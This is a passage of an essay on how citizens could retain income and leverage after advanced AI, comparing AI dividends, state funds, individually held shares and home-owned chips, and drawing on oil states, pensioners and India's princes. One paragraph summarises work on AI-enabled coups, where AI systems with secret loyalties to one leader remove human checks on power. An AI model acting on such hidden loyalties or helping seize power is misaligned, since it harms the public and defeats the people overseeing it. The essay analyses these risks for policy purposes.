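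Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the payouts themselves, because a government that hands out the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over everyone who depends on the payments. Canada's government used such leverage in 2022, when it invoked emergency powers against lorry drivers blockading Ottawa and had banks freeze more than 200 accounts. A court ruled that it had used those powers unlawfully, but only long after the protest had ended. Someone who lived entirely on an AI dividend would have even more to lose by protesting.

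Kulveit and colleagues would still tax AI revenue progressively, partly to subsidise human work in important industries. They expect such measures mostly to buy time, since countries that give up some of the gains from AI may fall behind those that don't. *The Intelligence Curse* raises the same worry about a basic income that one country funds by taxing AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism seems reasonable, because strikes, riots or a collapse in consumer spending could frighten investors and delay new data centres, which would leave people with some leverage for longer. But the delay would help them only if they used it to secure more lasting protection.

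People could also lose their leverage suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators today need soldiers who obey and civil servants who turn up for work, so thousands of people have a chance to refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader would remove this check. *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to try.

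The main remedies Davidson and colleagues propose address control of AI rather than income from it. They say AI developers should audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties, and governments should buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Dividends would do almost nothing to prevent a coup. A public fund could even make a coup easier if its votes gave a single president influence over every leading AI company.

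### Do oil states show what would happen?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they had been to begin with. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale because of it. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, they can afford strong security forces, and their people are less likely to move into the skilled jobs that tend to give workers political influence.

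Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries such as Kuwait and Denmark can't separate the effect of oil from that of their other differences. A bad government may also cause dependence on oil by driving other industries away. So they followed the same countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

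Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined this evidence in 2014. They largely accepted the result for earlier decades, but found that since the 1970s, oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies in that decade, so it makes sense that oil money began to protect rulers only once they received most of it.

Oil discoveries offer a better test, because they depend partly on luck. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend would suggest. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy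 for more than 60 years when it found oil in 1969.

So oil seems to keep dictators in power without usually destroying established democracies. If AI has the same effect, that is fairly good news for Americans and Europeans, and bad news for people in countries that are undemocratic when AGI arrives. But the comparison may be too optimistic even for the democracies, because no oil state has been able to replace its army, police and civil service with machines.

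Oil-rich autocrats have also differed greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

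Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a communist-backed rebellion in the early 1970s and had good reason to win people over. If this explanation is right, Omanis got clinics partly because ignoring them was dangerous for the sultan. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler with reliable surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear.

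### When capital no longer needs workers

Even if governments keep enforcing property rights, a small stake may not grow as fast as large ones. The economist Thomas Piketty claims that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns, but *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more machines, each extra machine earned less and the workers who could operate it earned more. Capital's share of income in developed countries therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

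If machines can do all the work themselves, this limit disappears. An extra robot is still useful no matter how many there already are, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, as Meade feared.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for listed shares. If all kinds of wealth did equally well under full automation, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer families hold most of their wealth in houses, which are of little use to an AI company, so Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 for income instead. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

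Suppose all capital earns 10 per cent a year and the public owns half of it. The public spends half of its return and reinvests the rest, while private owners reinvest everything. After 15 years the public owns a third of the total, and after 30 years a fifth. The public is still richer by then, because its capital and the payments from it are more than four times as large as at the start. But private owners would have four times as much capital as the public, and could spend some of it on politics.

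Trammell and Patel would counter this with high, progressive taxes on capital and especially on large inheritances, perhaps with a grant for every baby. They would rather spread capital than income because owning capital also gives people some power. Without that advantage, they write, the state might as well own everything and divide the income equally. This is a good argument for putting shares in people's own names, though it assumes the owners could act together.

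Taxing capital would be difficult if owners could easily move it. Suppose someone has equal amounts invested in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. With returns of 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Governments would therefore have to cooperate and would have little time to arrange it.

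Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, accepts most of this arithmetic but not Trammell and Patel's assumption that people will still own the capital, control the AI and be able to rely on property law indefinitely. In his reply, *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of Stratechery also finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz isn't much bothered by inequality in itself, and would happily let someone else own a galaxy in return for a long and comfortable life. But he agrees that great wealth tends to turn into power, and thinks people without leverage would depend on charity.

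Mowshowitz's argument implies that citizen stakes would add no protection. If voters still controlled the government, he would expect them to redistribute enormous amounts whether or not they owned shares, so the shares would be unnecessary. If voters had lost control, whoever had taken it would decide what they got, and their shares would be worthless.

The best reply is that many countries are somewhere in between. A government may rig elections and punish critics but still enforce ordinary contracts because it wants investors to trust it. People who own shares on the same terms as those investors might keep their income for years after the government stopped paying benefits. Ownership is most useful in such countries, and nobody knows how many there would be after AGI.

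The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owners would keep control, even if everyone respected their property rights. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power, even in countries where nobody seized their estates. Factories and railways earned much more than farmland, and most of them belonged to people outside the aristocracy.

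Millidge imagines growth in rounds, with newcomers gaining some of the wealth in each. If they gain 1 per cent each round, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers have usually gained more than half. If they gained exactly half each round, the original owners would have about 3 per cent after five rounds. This time the newcomers could be AI systems, if they are allowed to own property, which is why Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning it.

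A citizen stake could shrink in the same way if it covered only today's companies. OpenAI's offer would be worth very little if a company founded in 2030 put OpenAI out of business. Sanders's levy would do better because it also covers new companies. A fund that bought only listed shares would miss start-ups in the years when they grow fastest, and this problem is getting worse. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

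Still, the aristocrats' decline was quite comfortable. The Grosvenor family owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive areas, more than three centuries after acquiring the land. Millidge likewise thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

### Pensioners and princes

Retired people are perhaps the best evidence that a group can keep its income after it stops working. American pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet Social Security pays them more than $1 trillion a year and few politicians dare to propose cutting it. Pensioners vote in large numbers. About 75 per cent of citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 election, compared with 48 per cent of those under 25.

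But pensioners also have the support of workers, whom the government needs. Workers worry about their parents and expect to retire themselves. If AI replaced the workers too, nearly everyone would have an interest in keeping the payments, but this public support would protect the payments only if the government still had to win fair elections.

India's princes are a less encouraging example. When India became independent, they handed their states over in return for yearly payments, which the new constitution guaranteed. By 1970 they had little left to bargain with, and Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments by presidential order. The Supreme Court struck down the order. Gandhi then won a large majority in the 1971 election, and that December parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments.

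A democracy had good reasons to stop paying the princes, but they had given up their power in exchange for that income, and the constitution guaranteed it. The property they held in their own names lasted longer than their right to be paid. Many kept their palaces, and some turned them into hotels.

Owners can also spend money to defend what they own. One per cent of the $350 billion a year that Sanders's office expects from his fund would be $3.5 billion, not far below the $4.4 billion that all organisations spent on lobbying the federal government in 2024. A commission that the president can dismiss would be very unlikely to spend it on opposing the president, but an independent trust might. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests, which could help small shareholders without time to follow company business. None of this would be much use against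 a government that ignored its courts, because no group of small shareholders could pay for an army able to defeat the state's.

Trammell and Patel suggest another source of power: people no longer needed for production might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. One contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a reply under their essay that the weapons involved mostly endanger people, not a state that runs on machines. A government would also have a strong reason to watch or confine a population that could threaten it. The objection seems right, and a society that relied on such threats would be frightening to live in anyway.

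A more attractive plan is to distribute shares while people still have bargaining power. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning call for distributing the benefits of AI early, "before it's too late". Workers who can still strike are much better placed to demand strong legal protection for their shares than people who have been unemployed for ten years. Early owners would also get used to the income and vote to keep it, as Alaskans do, though their payments have still been cut. The plan works only if people keep their shares, which many Russians did not. The payments must also be large enough to influence how people vote, and few would change their vote over $6 a year from OpenAI.

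### Which stakes are hardest to take away?

Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares a basic income, free public services, individually owned capital and sovereign wealth funds. The table ranks four kinds of stake from easiest to hardest to revoke.

| Stake | How a government could take it away | What the holder still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | Leave it out of the budget | Legislators |
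| Share in a state fund | Cut the payout or spend the fund | Legislators and the fund's managers |
| Share in the holder's own name | Pass a law to seize it and win in court | Judges, the share registry and company directors |
| AI chip at home or in a co-operative | Find it and take it, or stop sales of new ones | Electricity, chip makers and published models |

A government can reduce the real value of a yearly payment by not raising it in line with prices. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, a fixed payment loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Politicians may find this easier than an open cut because the loss is gradual.

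A state fund is somewhat safer because the assets exist even in a year when the government is short of cash. But a government in trouble may be tempted to use them for something else. Ireland spent years building a reserve fund for future pensions, then put about €20 billion of it into its failing banks during the financial crisis. It may have had no good alternative, but the people whose pensions the fund was meant to support had no individual claims on it, and so no basis for objecting.

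Shares in people's own names are harder to take, particularly in the United States, where the constitution requires the government to pay for property it seizes. But other governments have taken individual savings fairly easily. In 2010 Hungary told about three million people with private pension accounts to return to the state system or lose their rights to a future state pension. Around 97 per cent returned, and the state took over roughly $14 billion.

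Argentina took almost $30 billion from private pension accounts in 2008 and promised their owners state pensions in return. The accounts had held shares in many of the country's biggest companies, so the government became a shareholder in them. In 2011 it scrapped a rule that had capped its votes at 5 per cent in each company, and used its larger vote to put more of its own people on their boards.

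Pension accounts were easy to take because a few large firms managed them all under one law. Ordinary shares held at many brokers would be harder to take. It would probably also help if citizens held the same class of share as foreign investors and the rich, because a government could not cancel the citizens' shares without frightening people whose money it still wanted.

A government can't cancel a chip in someone's home by editing a register, but it could order owners to hand over their chips, as President Roosevelt did with most privately held gold in 1933. Americans received $20.67 an ounce, and less than a year later the government raised the official price to $35. A single chip is about as easy to hide as gold, but a co-operative's rack of 72 chips uses as much electricity as dozens of homes, so the power company would notice it.

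Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips, unlike gold, lose 30 per cent of their value each year. At that rate, a $25,000 H100 would be worth about $4,200 after five years, and its owner would need to buy a replacement from one of a few manufacturers. A government could therefore gradually deprive owners of useful computing power by restricting chip sales, without searching their homes.

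One H100 chip rented out all year at $2 an hour would bring in about $17,500 before electricity and other costs, a little more than the US poverty guideline for one person. But there are far too few of these chips for everyone to have one, and a chip kept at home would earn less than one in a data centre. For now, owning hardware could give people some independence in how they use AI but very little income.

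Drago and Laine mention confidential computing as a substitute until chips get cheaper. People would run their own programs in someone else's data centre, with technical proof that the operator couldn't read their data. However, the operator could still switch the machine off.

People would be safer with several of these stakes than with one. To leave them with nothing, a government would have to cut a payment in the legislature, take their shares through the courts and collect chips from their homes. Each step would give people a warning and some time to resist while they still had resources to do so.
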